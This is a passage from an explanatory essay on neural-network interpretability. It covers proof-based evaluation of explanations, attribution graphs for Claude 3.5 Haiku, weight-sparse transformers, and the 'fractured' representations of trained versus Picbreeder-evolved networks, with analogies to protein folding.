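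| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy (%) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9 | 2³⁰ |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3 | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2²¹ | 70.2 | 2¹³ |
| Simplify the weight matrices further | 2²¹ | 28.3 | 2¹³ |

The last column gives how many values someone would still have to measure if the explanation were correct. Without an explanation it is 2³⁰, because the network produces 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs. The simpler sequences make the proof about four million times shorter and reduce accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 reduces accuracy by another 25 points.

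Using an explanation of a network to prove how accurate the network is gives the strictest test of whether its computation is compressible. The proof has to assume the worst possible values, for every input, for the parts that the explanation leaves out, whereas an ordinary test sets them to their average values. Relying more on the explanation shortens the proof but lowers the proven accuracy wherever the explanation doesn't match the network exactly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method therefore assesses accuracy and simplicity together, and can do so for explanations obtained by any other method. It also prevents researchers from using the network's final output as the summary, because calculating that output for every input is the longest proof.

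The main obstacle is error without visible structure. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each changing a score by 0.01 up or down. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues hit this problem when they simplified three matrices that the network multiplies together. The error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

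Q would probably fail this test too, because some conformations at any given Q are deep traps, which would make a worst-case bound on the folding time useless. The short formula for folding works because it predicts an average, in which most differences between conformations cancel. Gross and colleagues similarly suggest replacing worst-case guarantees for networks with arguments about typical errors.

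### How much of a language model can researchers explain?

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so neurons are poor units for describing its computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate a model's blocks of neurons. This network uses millions of features, of which at most a few hundred are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a type of word. An attribution graph shows which features influenced each other and the output on a particular prompt.

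*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento, so the intermediate step does affect the output. However, the graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

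Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Other measurements also show large gaps:

- The features left a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent in an 18-layer research model and 21.7 per cent in Haiku.
- With the features in place of its neurons, the research model made the same top prediction as before on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts on which the model was very confident, so the figure for ordinary text is probably higher.
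- With a related method, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 6 per cent at a language model's first layer to 53 per cent at layer 22, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

A graph can be smaller if it explains less. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, compared with 0.70 for 55 nodes and 0.58 for 27. A score of 1 would mean that features accounted for all the influences on the important nodes.

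Some of the gaps are important. The graphs don't explain the model's attention, so they can show that a model chose option B in a multiple-choice question without showing how it recognised the right answer. When a user scrambled the letters of a request for malicious software, the model refused, but the graph for the scrambled words was almost entirely unexplained error. Errors also build up from layer to layer, as they did in the proofs. When researchers changed a feature, the effects were reasonably close to the prediction one layer later but much further off many layers later.

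Each graph also applies to only one prompt. A short description should reuse the same variables for many inputs, but features are often too specific for that. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. They grouped related features by hand, which makes a graph easier to read but depends on the researcher's judgement.

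Even addition looks less tidy in Haiku than in the small networks. Some of its features stand for sums that end in 5, others for sums of about 50, and others for particular pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9. Kumar and colleagues see such collections of rules of thumb as a sign of internal disorder, but these features may be more orderly than that. If one feature narrows a sum to the numbers from 88 to 97 and another indicates that it ends in 5, the answer must be 95. The small networks combine frequencies in a similar way.

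All of these measurements except the one on unexplained variance describe models and tools from 2024 and 2025. They show that researchers had not found a short description, but a better choice of features might still reveal one.

### Training for few connections

A short description may also be easier to find if training favours it directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

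They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it about as well as required with everything outside the circuit held at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss on code. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

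The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another records whether it is single or double. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type.

A sparse model's circuit for closing nested lists gives stronger evidence, because it led to a correct prediction about new inputs. The circuit estimates how deeply the brackets are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. In a long list, the average should become too weak, and the model should close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse model made the predicted error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability that had trained without the sparsity constraint.

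*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tries to explain single weights. It succeeds for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both circuit size and capability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In more complicated tasks, many concepts were still spread over several nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

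In the terms used for proteins, this is direct selection. It shows that networks with short descriptions exist for these tasks and that training can reach them when it limits the number of connections. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, which has no such limit. Gao and colleagues also linked sparse models to ordinary ones, so that changing a feature in the sparse model translated into a change in the ordinary one. In two examples, the ordinary model's output moved in the expected direction, which suggests that the two models share at least some structure.

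### Training for the output alone

The picture-drawing networks that Kumar and colleagues compared are at the other extreme. Picbreeder's users bred one network, and gradient descent trained another to draw the same skull. The bred network draws both sides of the skull with the same calculation, which is symmetric from the early layers onward. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the final layer, so the two sides apparently have separate calculations that happen to match. Changing one weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network produces only meaningless distortions.

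Kumar and colleagues call this kind of organisation fractured and entangled. The trained network reaches the right result in a complicated way, as does Top7, which its designers selected only for the stability of its final structure.

Gradient descent may not be the main cause. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm without human users, rewarding networks for matching a fixed picture. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Picbreeder's users had no fixed target and kept choosing pictures they found interesting. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull. A network that changes in orderly ways is more likely to have interesting descendants, so choosing interesting pictures probably favours internal order indirectly. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports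 a partial repetition with AI models as the users, which fits this explanation. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one from gradient descent, but no single weight controlled the mouth or eyes.

The difference also affects later learning. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) compared networks that compute the absolute value of x. In a network built by hand, one weight can set the slope on both sides of zero. They repeatedly trained the networks toward a new slope and back, using only positive inputs, and then tested them on negative ones. The hand-built networks forgot much less than ordinary trained ones, and the Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage with pictures. But even the hand-built network lost its symmetry if the new slope was too far from the old one.

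Gradient descent can reach a fairly orderly solution if the network has a suitable shape. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained its weights from random values, and the result was partly orderly. They also removed neurons that nearly duplicated others, which cut a trained network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its internal patterns clearer and more symmetric. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights did not have this effect, so it matters which connections remain as well as how many. The network also needed the right number of layers, which differed from picture to picture.

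Their score for order is the share of weights that can change slightly while an AI model still recognises the picture. A weight that does almost nothing would also count, so the score partly measures robustness. This may be less of a flaw than it seems, because robustness to noise and a lack of internal conflict occurred together in Sakata and colleagues' spins.

### Objections to the evidence of disorder

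Each of these picture-drawing networks learns only one picture, and training on a single skull does little to favor one shared representation of its two symmetric sides over two separate ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might unify the two sides. The addition networks show that gradient descent can find an orderly method when thousands of examples follow one rule and training includes weight decay.

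For large models, much of the evidence of disorder comes from inconsistent answers. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right. That could mean one method has replaced several, or that the separate methods have all become accurate. The answers alone don't show which.

A network may also look disordered because it is described in the wrong variables. Many neurons in the addition network follow waves that rise and fall dozens of times between 0 and 112, which would look like noise to someone who didn't know about the circles. To address a version of this objection, Kumar and colleagues looked at the trained skull network's activity in different combinations of neurons, and changed its weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The network still looked disordered, while the Picbreeder network still varied in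 meaningful ways. A simple change of axes is therefore unlikely to reveal hidden order. A less obvious redescription, such as placing the inputs on circles, still might, but it would also have to explain why small changes to the weights do so much damage.

A summary can be useful without being complete. Q leaves out nearly everything about a conformation and still predicts folding times, so a reconstruction error of 20 per cent doesn't by itself make a description of a language model useless. Its usefulness depends on whether the omitted part averages out. In the addition network it evidently does, because performance improved without it. In language models the errors build up over layers, and on some prompts they hide the decisive step. Whether a summary is adequate may also depend on its purpose. Q predicts folding times but misses the few contacts that control a protein's function, and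 a safety problem could likewise depend on a small part of a model that hardly affects its average behaviour.

Researchers could test this by swapping the unexplained parts of the model's activity between two prompts on which the same features are active. If the outputs stayed the same across many pairs, the features would be as good a summary as Q is for a fast-folding protein. If the outputs changed, the unexplained parts would contain something the description should include.
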